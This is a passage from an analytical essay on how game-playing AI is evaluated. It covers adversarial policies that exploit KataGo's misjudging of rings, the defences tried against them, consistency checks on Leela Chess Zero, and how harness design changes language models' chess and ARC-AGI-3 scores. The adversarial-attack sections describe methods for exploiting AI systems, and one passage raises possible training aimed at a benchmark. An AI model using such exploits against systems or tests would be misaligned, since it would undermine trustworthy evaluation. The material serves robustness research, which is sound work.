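Human players showed that other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played other programs, so it kept mispredicting their moves, but a person can adapt to a new opponent. The team's Go expert learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program then available on KGS, an online Go server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically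 anyone. The same method beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when the expert played them at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo and several more programs.

### Cycles among strong players

Even beginners can beat the adversary. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on KGS, where its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search modeled human opponents as copies of KataGo, which may have made it lose some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

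KataGo would easily beat these players, so the three form a cycle. This seems to contradict the theory from *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) that games become more transitive as skill rises.

Czarnecki and colleagues picture the strategies in a game as a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's general skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies at that skill level beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrow at both ends, so cycles should be rare among very strong players and among players who are extremely good at losing.

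The mathematical part of the paper proves that enormous cycles exist, but only among weak strategies. In the proof, each strategy identifies itself to its opponent through its early moves, while either side can still win. The two players then produce the result their designer chose in advance for that pairing, even if one of them has to lose on purpose. If the players can exchange enough information, the designer can create any pattern of wins and losses, including one giant cycle. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits this way, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

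Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that cycles disappear among strong players and support the hypothesis with measurements of nine games, but this proof does not imply it.

They also describe an idealised game in which strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. In such a game, a cycle can't span more than one layer, because a lower strategy would have to beat a higher one. If Go worked like this, KataGo would belong to the same layer as the adversary and the amateurs who beat it.

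Height on the spinning top measures closeness to perfect play, not success against people, so a superhuman program can still be below the narrow part. KataGo loses 97 percent of its games to a beginner-level opponent, so it is far from perfect. The hypothesis may still be true of players much closer to perfection. But the attack refutes the practical conclusion that superhuman programs are already in the narrow part, where one rating would be enough to forecast their results against anyone.

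### Defending KataGo

After Wang and colleagues published the attack, KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues then tested his defence and two of their own.

As a defence, KataGo's developer started some of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. These made up about 0.08 percent of the games from December 2022, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which never beat the December 2023 network. But after Tseng and colleagues trained an updated version of the adversary further against that network, it won 92 percent of games (91 in their appendix), and 65 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

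They also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. Another adversary got KataGo to give away two stones when KataGo needed to capture one stone in return. The recapture was illegal because Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The adversary won 91 percent of its games against KataGo at 512 visits.

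In February 2024, the developer added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the other attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained one more adversary, which built larger, longer rings and won 75 percent of its games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

As a second defence, they automated this contest. They trained KataGo against the current adversary until its win rate levelled off, then retrained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated the process for nine rounds. In most rounds KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and with some search it usually beat the older ones too. But a new adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81 percent of its games against the final KataGo at 512 visits. More search reduced this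 adversary's win rate to 4 percent at 4,096 visits, but the adversary from the ninth round still won 42 percent at 65,536 visits.

This defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. The undefended network that Wang and colleagues had attacked won 66 percent of its games against the defended one when both used 4,096 visits. The defended network did much better against the original adversary, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the opponent.

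The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the program's convolutional network evaluated groups by a local method that failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals, but an adversary trained against it beat it in 78 percent of games, again by capturing rings.

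The table compares the main attacks. Its last column gives the total computing used to train the adversary, as a share of the computing used to train the program it attacked.

| Program under attack | Its visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
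| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues put the cost of the original attack at 14 percent, because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's own training.)

The adversary that beat the transformer program used more computing in total than that program did, although most of it went into the adversary's earlier training against KataGo. The result shows that transformers can have the same weakness, but not that an adversary could be trained from scratch to beat this program with little computing. The original adversary, with no extra training, also won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits.

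A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a network cut the attack's probability of success from 70 to 24 percent on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. However, those games came from an existing adversary, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried did well against old attacks but failed against new ones.

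Ju and colleagues' experiment also bears on the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that meets only itself may never have to judge rings correctly. But the convolutional network with the 70 percent figure had learned from a million human games, so self-play isn't necessary for the weakness. The transformer program shows that convolution isn't necessary either. Both networks learned from normal games, where rings are rare whether people or programs are playing. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because KataGo went on misjudging new kinds of ring after more than a year of training on old ones.

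The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the stronger networks with a larger design that KataGo's developer began releasing that same month, so their results do not show whether the versions of KataGo in use in 2025 and 2026 would lose to a newly trained adversary.

### Searching for bad positions

Researchers can also search for positions that a program handles badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which is faster than building an adversary because it needs no training.

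In 2022 Lan and colleagues searched for small changes to Go positions. They added two moves that hardly affected the winning chances, as judged by KataGo with 800 visits, and found that KataGo with fewer than 50 visits then played badly. Wang and colleagues object that the record of recent moves in these positions implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. They add that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could win much more easily in other ways. The positions are still a fair test of expert mastery, which covers every legal position, but they are weak evidence about what a real opponent could achieve.

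Consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero give a rough idea of how common the positions it misjudges are. Leela scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* reports how often two scores that should match differ by more than a given amount when Leela searches 400 positions for each score.

| Check | Differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
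|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Rotating a chess position makes no difference if castling is impossible and there are no pawns, which move in only one direction. But in the most striking examples, rotating or mirroring a position changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69 percent. The researchers randomly generated the positions without pawns, which are rare in serious games. The other three checks used 400,000 positions from a database of real games.

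One of those positions, from a master-level game, shows that an inconsistency can matter in play. Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black dropped to zero, because White could now force checkmate.

The researchers found large failures more often when they replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that have produced the biggest inconsistencies so far. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05 percent of boards without pawns, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2 to 0.5 percent. Although the genetic algorithm found more of these large differences, it found fewer differences above 0.05 overall, at about 9 percent compared with 15 percent for random sampling.

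More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Searching eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of three to seven. Stockfish, which uses a different kind of search, also failed in some positions on every type of check.

### Do rare failures matter?

Someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games could reasonably ignore most of this. The program had been public since 2019 and many amateurs and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Rings are so uncommon in normal play that a program could misjudge every one and still have an excellent record.

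Leela's large errors are also rare, though one is more likely over a whole game than on a single move. If 0.03 percent of its recommended moves led to a change of more than 0.5 in its evaluation, and it made 40 moves per game, about one game in 80 would contain such a move. Many of these errors would not change the result, because the opponent would have to notice the opportunity.

The argument from rarity is much weaker when an opponent can choose the position. A program might win 99 percent of its games against ordinary players but 3 percent against players who know its weakness. It would then win 98.9 percent of its games overall if one opponent in a thousand knew the weakness, and 51 percent if half did. The 98.9 percent figure may accurately summarize years of games, but it stops being a good forecast once more players learn how to exploit the weakness.

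The human wins show that other opponents can learn the attack, which needs neither an exact sequence of moves nor a large computer. A strong player learned it from game records, and a human expert also reproduced attacks on the defended versions of KataGo and on the transformer program. These wins did not require playing better Go than the program in general.

It is less clear how far the result applies beyond Go. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They also suggest that methods that train a population of different players, or that aim more directly at unexploitable play, might be safer than self-play. Programs designed to be hard to exploit have beaten professionals at poker, but Lisý and Bowling show why a winning record doesn't prove that a poker program is hard to exploit either.

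## Language models tested through different interfaces and rules

KataGo's network receives the board as a grid of numbers, and the program around it rules out illegal moves. A language model, a program trained to predict and write text, often has no such support. It has to work out the position from a description, keep track of what has happened, choose a move and write it in the exact form the test software accepts. A mistake at any of these steps can lose the game, and the final score does not show which step went wrong.

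Rare errors add up over a game. A model that writes an unusable move on 1 percent of its turns, and forfeits the game when it does, will have forfeited about a third of its games by move 40, however good its other moves are. A change in the harness, the software between the model and the game, can therefore change the same model's score a great deal.

### Losing at chess without being checkmated

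*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models against a player that moves at random. On each turn, a model could request the current board or a list of legal moves, or submit a move. It did not see the earlier moves of the game. It lost if it gave three invalid replies in a row or went through ten steps without moving, and the game was a draw after 100 moves by each side.

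The table shows how 30 games ended for six of the models. The last column counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half, so a model that draws every game scores 50 percent.

| Model | Won | Drawn | Lost by checkmate | Lost on format | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| o3, low effort | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 48% |
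| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 90% | 6.7% | 0% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 90% | 3% |

DeepSeek-R1 lost 18 of its 30 games through format errors and none by checkmate. It finished the other 12, winning 7 and drawing 5. Qwen2.5-Max finished all its games and won none, but it ranks above R1 because a draw scores more than a forfeit. If only finished games counted, R1 would score 79 percent and the order would reverse. That figure probably overstates R1's strength, since long, difficult games give a model more chances to make a format error, and those forfeited games would be excluded.

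The two low scores therefore have different causes. R1 could often beat this opponent when it managed to submit its moves. Qwen2.5-Max handled the format without trouble and could request the legal moves every turn, but it could not checkmate an opponent that moved at random within 100 moves. Part of this failure may still come from the test, because a model without a move history has to plan again every turn.

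Grading each move with a chess engine gives a measure of skill that depends less on format. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it cut the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31 percent of its moves, while o4-mini blundered on 11 percent at low reasoning effort and 4 percent at medium effort. Reasoning effort controls how much private text a model writes before it answers, and it contributes to strength somewhat as the search budget does in an AlphaZero-style program.

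### Changing what the model sees

Kolasani and colleagues then kept the random opponent and changed the interface for two models, both at low reasoning effort. The scores are percentages.

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Usual: model requests the board and legal moves | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always shown | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always shown | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both always shown, so the model only has to move | 71.7 | 96.7 |
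| The same, with previous moves shown | 66.7 | 95.0 |
| Board drawn in plain text characters | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board as a single line of chess notation | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Previous moves shown | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| No list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Model plays White | 78.3 | 83.3 |

With 30 games per set-up, chance could produce differences of 15 percentage points or more, so most of the smaller changes mean little. The rise in o4-mini's score from 73 to 97 percent is harder to attribute to chance. The model had the same information available in both set-ups but had to request it in the first, so part of what looked like weak chess was trouble with the procedure.

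Grok 3 Mini scored lower than o4-mini in every configuration, but the size of the gap varied. It was less than 2 points when the harness showed the previous moves and 50 points when it withheld the list of legal moves. Without the list, Grok 3 Mini's score fell by 25 points, while o4-mini's did not fall. This suggests that Grok 3 Mini had relied on the list to avoid illegal moves.

Combining models is another way to deal with format errors. Kolasani and colleagues tried set-ups in which several models propose a reply and another writes the final one. They suggest pairing a model that reasons well but follows instructions badly, such as R1, with one that follows instructions well. But a higher score for the pair would not all come from strength in R1 that format errors had hidden. On its own, GPT-4o scored 48 percent, almost entirely by drawing, and R1 scored 32 percent. Pairing them could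 therefore score 16 points more than R1 alone even if GPT-4o made no use of R1's proposals. Running GPT-4o alone with the same instructions would show how much it contributes.

Success against a random player also predicts little about how well a model plays against a better opponent. Kolasani and colleagues matched the strongest models against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable skill, and estimated the Elo rating of o3 with low reasoning effort at 758. The scale is based on games on Chess.com, where 758 is only slightly above average. These matches included games that ended in timeouts and other technical errors, which the researchers had excluded from the results against the random player, so the rating depends partly on how reliably the provider's servers responded.

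Some studies from 2023 and 2024 found that language models played chess surprisingly well. Kolasani and colleagues point out that many of those findings came from a few models under ideal prompts, or from models that continued a written record of a game. Game records are common on the web and therefore familiar to language models, so continuing one may bring out knowledge that a diagram and a set of commands do not. It also makes memorised openings easier to repeat.

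All the models in these chess tests date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores no longer reflect what language models can do. But the effect of the interface was at least as large in 2026.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that runs the test, scores each completed level by comparing the model's number of actions with a human reference:

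level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the reference gets 25 percent for that level, and one that fails to finish gets nothing. Credit for beating the reference is capped, and later levels count more than early ones.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gave two sets of results for the same model, both from the Semi-Private games, which ARC Prize does not publish.

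| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps the notes it chooses to write, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which replaces a record that has grown too long with a summary so that the model can continue. Neither harness includes the games' rules or advice on how to win.

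Reasoning effort made a large difference with one harness and hardly any with the other. Astra with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model that reasons a little leaves some conclusions out of its notes and loses them when the harness discards its private reasoning, while a model that writes no private reasoning loses nothing. Luck may also have played a part, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each result.

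The lower scores seem to come mainly from games that Astra never finished. The 25 public and 55 Semi-Private games make 480 combinations of game and reasoning effort, and Astra solved 167 of these with both harnesses. With the Provider Adapter, it solved nearly everything in the Semi-Private set. If the public games went similarly and Astra played them all at every effort level, it must have failed most of the remaining combinations with the Standard harness. On the 167 combinations it solved with both, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and took less than a third of the time of the Standard runs.

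OpenAI had argued for such a harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the then official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on those games.

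OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for each setting, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. They do show how easily people can misread a model's failures. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize researchers had reviewed 160 recorded games and reasoning traces to see why two earlier models scored below 1 percent. When OpenAI's researchers reviewed Sol's games in the same way, Sol at first seemed a poor reasoner to them too. A trace can show that a model keeps forgetting its plan, but researchers have to rerun the model with better memory to tell whether the harness caused the forgetting.

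### Whether the harness belongs to the system

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, so that models are compared under equal conditions. ARC Prize also argues that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness, since it provides everything needed and lets the model decide what to write down.

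OpenAI replies that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its own products run them this way. On this view, a harness that discards the reasoning tests a system that hardly anyone uses. The same harness may also affect models unequally, because a model trained to keep good notes will lose less performance than one trained to rely on its private reasoning, even if both are equally good at the games.

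According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considers this acceptable if the testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

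Chollet's line is sensible because it separates help with memory from help with the games. Which score to use depends on what someone wants to predict. The 99.9 percent score is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own settings, while the 62.7 percent score is more relevant to comparing how well different models manage with the same sparse interface. Both scores were obtained with a harness, since a language model needs software to show it the screen and carry out its actions.

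Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent, from the Provider Adapter, with Sol's 7.8 percent, from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, which is still an eightfold improvement.

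A similar mismatch affects the claim that Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 38.3 to 30.2 percent. Sol's figure came from OpenAI's settings on the public games, while Opus 5's came from the official harness on the Semi-Private ones. The choice of games matters as well as the harness, since Sol's score with the official harness was 13.3 percent on the public set and 7.8 percent on the other. (ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public set as the harder of the two, which does not fit Sol's results.)

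### Harnesses that add knowledge or tools

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code as well as preserve its memory. Astra wrote map readers, search programs and planners. For a maze game with moving guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the human testers had no such tools.

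Software companies have reported still larger gains from their own harnesses. Strands Agents reports 99.95 percent for Opus 5, against the official 30.16 percent. Outsiders can test only on the public games, so the two scores probably come from different games as well as different harnesses. The higher score is also a company's claim about its own product.

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 percent using manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent had written, which clearly included knowledge of the games. Gemini's score shows that it could follow good instructions, but not that it could have worked out the rules itself, which is the main thing the benchmark is meant to test.

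A harness designed around some games may also fail on others. In tests before the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game without a special harness and 97.1 percent with one that Duke University researchers had developed using a few other games. The higher score shows that the model could read the screen and submit actions. On a second game, it scored zero both with and without the harness.

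The evidence from Pokémon is weaker. OpenAI reports that Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* with a harness that showed it only images, and Strands Agents reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 also finished the game using screenshots. These runs show that each model could complete a long game with its harness, but not how much the harness contributed, because neither run has a matching run on a different harness.

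### Following written rules

Changing the rules tests whether a model can play by the rules it is given or only by the ones it already knows. In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game in a formal language just before it has to use them. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tests four language models on 35 games whose rules are given in this form.

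In these tests, each model had to work out the position after a given move, list the legal moves, or follow a game through several moves. In one task the model chose the moves itself, but they only had to be legal, so none of the tasks measured how well the models played. An exact simulator supplied the correct answers.

A position in this language is a list of facts, such as which piece is on each square. The researchers scored each answer by its overlap with the correct list, dividing the number of facts that appear in both by the number that appear in either. They also recorded how often the whole list was right. The table gives both scores for the position after one move.

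| Model | Checkers, overlap | Checkers, fully correct | Chess, fully correct | All 35 games, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 100% | 85% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.999 | 95% | 85% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.994 | 85% | 80% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.956 | 25% | 15% | 31.3% |

The overlap score is easy to overrate because most moves leave nearly all the board unchanged. If a position consists of 64 facts, one per square, and a move changes two of them, then copying the old position gets 62 facts right. The copied and correct positions together contain 66 different facts, so the overlap is 62/66, or 0.94. Llama's 0.956 in checkers is hardly better, and the share of fully correct answers is a much more accurate measure.

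Even a low error rate becomes a problem when a model has to track a game without seeing the board. If errors were independent, a model that is right 95.6 percent of the time after one move would have the correct position after ten moves 64 percent of the time. At 83.6 percent per move, that would fall to 17 percent. Real errors may not be independent, but Świechowski and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of moves grew. A harness that shows the current board on every turn, instead of only listing past moves, removes this source of error.

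Their collection of games includes ordinary checkers and a version with compulsory jumps. Comparing the two can show whether a model follows the written rules or falls back on the game it knows, but only if the task depends on which moves are legal. The new rule doesn't change what a jump does to the board, so a model could ignore it and still give the correct position after every move. The mistake would appear when the model lists the legal moves, a task on which the models generally did worse.

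To separate rule-following from familiarity, Świechowski and colleagues also replaced the meaningful names in the rules. A word like "rook" became a numbered term, an unrelated noun or a random string of characters, while the logic stayed the same. A model that relied on its knowledge of chess should do worse after the change. Random strings may also be harder to copy accurately, so a drop with them but not with unrelated nouns would suggest a problem reading the strings. The researchers report that three of the four models did well in most of their experiments.

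All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results set a lower limit on what newer ones can do. They also don't measure strategy, since someone can know every rule of chess and still lose every game.

### Puzzles of different sizes

For language models, a larger board is more text to read as well as a harder problem. In *PRIME*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on the N-Queens puzzle with boards from 4×4 to 12×12. The task is to place one queen in each row so that no two attack each other.

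Board size is only a rough guide to the puzzle's difficulty. If a player guesses at random but always puts exactly one queen in each row and column, the chance of a correct guess is the number of solutions divided by the number of such arrangements.

| Board | Solutions | Arrangements | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 2 | 24 | 8.3% |
| 5×5 | 10 | 120 | 8.3% |
| 6×6 | 4 | 720 | 0.56% |
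| 7×7 | 40 | 5,040 | 0.79% |
| 8×8 | 92 | 40,320 | 0.23% |
| 12×12 | 14,200 | 479,001,600 | 0.003% |

By this measure, 7×7 is slightly easier than 6×6. Models may also recall solutions instead of working them out, since an empty board of a given size is always the same puzzle and many textbooks print solutions to the famous 8×8 version. One model might recall an answer for 8×8 but fail on 6×6, while another works out the small boards but fails on the large ones. Which model ranks higher would then depend on board size, and an average over all the boards would hide this.

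Across all the trials, replacing a plain prompt with a structured one that drew attention to the constraints raised accuracy from 37.4 percent to 90.0 percent. Answers took 1.56 times as long with the structured prompt, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

The structured prompt helped small models most. Its relative gain in accuracy over the plain prompt was 244.9 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and 66.8 percent for one with 120 billion. This roughly halved the ratio of the larger model's accuracy to the smaller one's. If the larger model was twice as accurate with the plain prompt, the two would be about equal with the structured one. A ranking based on the plain prompt can therefore partly reflect how well models cope with poor instructions.

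Xu and colleagues then built a system with separate components for solving, checking and backtracking, and optimised it with reinforcement learning. It raised average accuracy on 86 algorithmic tasks from 26.8 to 93.8 percent, which they attribute mainly to repeated checking. The system is stronger than the original model alone, but the result is poor evidence of how much undetected ability that model had, because the added components check its answers and send it back to correct them.

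### Telling memory from skill

Memory can also produce high scores that don't carry over to other configurations. The following comparisons help separate it from the other causes.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same | Sign of that cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface failure | Board format, memory or list of legal moves | Model, game and opponent | The score rises sharply |
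| Memorised play | Starting position or names of the pieces | Interface and difficulty | The score falls |
| Lack of skill | Strength of the opponent | An interface the model handles well | Legal, well-formed moves that still lose |

The chess variant Chess960 is a good test for memorised openings because it shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 arrangements and keeps nearly all the other rules. If a model makes far more errors in the first ten moves than it does from the normal start, but plays equally well later, it was probably relying on known openings. If it also keeps submitting illegal moves, it may be misreading the unfamiliar position, so a tester should count illegal moves and bad moves separately.

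A random opponent has some of the same effect, because its moves soon lead to positions that aren't in any opening book. Memorised openings therefore probably don't explain o3's wins in Kolasani and colleagues' tests. They could matter much more against an engine or a person who plays the usual replies.

New games offer a broader check, though entirely new ones can be hard to find. OpenAI mentions a demonstration in which Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after Sol's training cutoff. Sol can't have memorised that challenge, but its training data may have covered the first *Slay the Spire* well. The demonstration is also a single success that Sol's maker chose to publicise.

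Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 may not carry over to other puzzle games. It scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, compared with about 20 percent for Anthropic's Fable models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5 and another model, Kimi K3. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

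In one Witness game built from common puzzle mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, which Anthropic could have done because the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public by the time it developed Opus 5. His tests can't show what data Anthropic used, and one game is weak evidence that the models' ranking reverses. But a model that can state the rules before its first move has learned them elsewhere, so its score on that game is a poor guide to how it will do on games whose rules are new to it.

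## Match and ladder records

Researchers chose the configurations in nearly all the tests described so far. In public matches, and on ladders (online systems that pair players and rate them from the results), the organisers, the matchmaking software and the opponents choose them instead. The records include opponents with many styles and, on a busy ladder, thousands of games. But they cover only the configurations that came up, and because nobody changes one feature while keeping everything else the same, it is often unclear why a program did worse in one group of games than in another.

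### Go before deep learning

Go programs played people on 9×9, 13×13 and 19×19 boards long before deep learning. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player can take a handicap of free stones at the start, about one for each amateur rank between the players. White gets points, called komi, for moving second.

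In 2006, Go programs were generally below 6 kyu, according to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017). Monte Carlo tree search appeared that year. It resembles AlphaZero's search, but it evaluates a position by playing it out to the end with partly random moves. Gelly and Silver's *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (2011) describes two additions that made MoGo the first program to reach dan level on 9×9. The best programs later reached high dan level on 9×9, but on 19×19 programs first held even a low dan rank in 2009, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, and reached about 6 dan by 2015.

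computer-go.info, a site run by Nick Wedd, lists games between people and leading programs. In the events below, the same professionals played on both boards. The last two columns show how many games the programs won.

| Date | Professionals | Programs | 9×9, no handicap | 19×19, with handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Catalin Taranu (5 dan) | MoGo | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1, nine stones |
| February 2009 | Chou Chun-Hsun (9 dan) | MoGo | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4, seven stones |
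| July 2010 | Catalin Taranu (5 dan) | MoGoTW | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1, seven stones |
| June 2011 | Four players | Several | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8, six stones |
| July 2013 | Chou Ping-Chiang (5 dan) | Several | 3 of 7 | 0 of 2, four and five stones |

The 2011 event gives the clearest comparison. The programs won a quarter of their games on each board size, but they received six handicap stones on 19×19.

At the same event, MoGoTW played ten professionals on 9×9 without a handicap and won 9 of 30 games, which corresponds to a gap of about 150 Elo points. The gap was far larger on 19×19. In the forum thread *Go questions*, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, said that the usual handicap against professionals was about five stones, worth more than 1,000 Elo points. With a gap that large, the weaker player would win about one game in 300 without a handicap.

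Even on 9×9, a program's results depended on its colour. With the usual komi of 7.5, for a long time programs could beat professionals only as White, and *9x9 GO AS BLACK WITH KOMI 7.5* reports the first two wins as Black. Colour may also explain part of MoGoTW's most one-sided result, a 20–0 win over the ten professionals on 7×7. The komi there was 9.5, and Go players believe that Black wins by nine points with perfect play, so White would have started in a winning position, but the list doesn't record who played White.

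The 9×9 matches also gave little sign of the progress programs were making on 19×19. Zen, one of the strongest programs of the time, lost all ten of its 9×9 games against five professionals in November 2012 and February 2014. Meanwhile, programs needed smaller handicaps to beat top professionals on 19×19. MoGo needed nine stones to beat an 8-dan professional in August 2008, while Zen and Crazy Stone beat 9-dan professionals with four stones between 2012 and 2014. All of these results come from small numbers of games.

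### Would progress on 9×9 carry over?

Developers argued about this at the time. Most of them experimented on 9×9 because results came much faster. In May 2007 one of them, Heikki Levanto, wrote that it might be time to focus less on 9×9. Mertin (2007) quotes his message in *9x9 and 19x19*, along with an announcement that a rating server for 19×19 programs was almost ready.

These programs relied more on search than on training, so the question was whether the same search would work on a bigger board. Some early measurements were encouraging. In tests against GNU Go, an older program built on hand-written Go knowledge, a Monte Carlo program needed about three times as many playouts on 13×13 as on 9×9 to keep the same win rate, and three times as many again on 19×19. Each playout also takes longer on a larger board, so going from 9×9 to 19×19 required roughly 30 to 40 times as much time per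 move. That increase was large, but far smaller than the exponential growth that would have made work on 9×9 pointless.

MoGo's early results also supported the optimists. It had led the 9×9 rating server since August 2006. That December, the *First KGS Slow Computer Go Tournament* gave each program almost 12 hours per game on 19×19 boards, so that Monte Carlo programs could show their strength with enough computing time. MoGo finished first of eight programs.

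The main reason for doubt was that a large board has room for problems that rarely arise on a small one. Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, list handling several simultaneous fights as a well-known weakness. If a playout resolves any one fight correctly 90 percent of the time, it resolves four independent fights all correctly only about 66 percent of the time.

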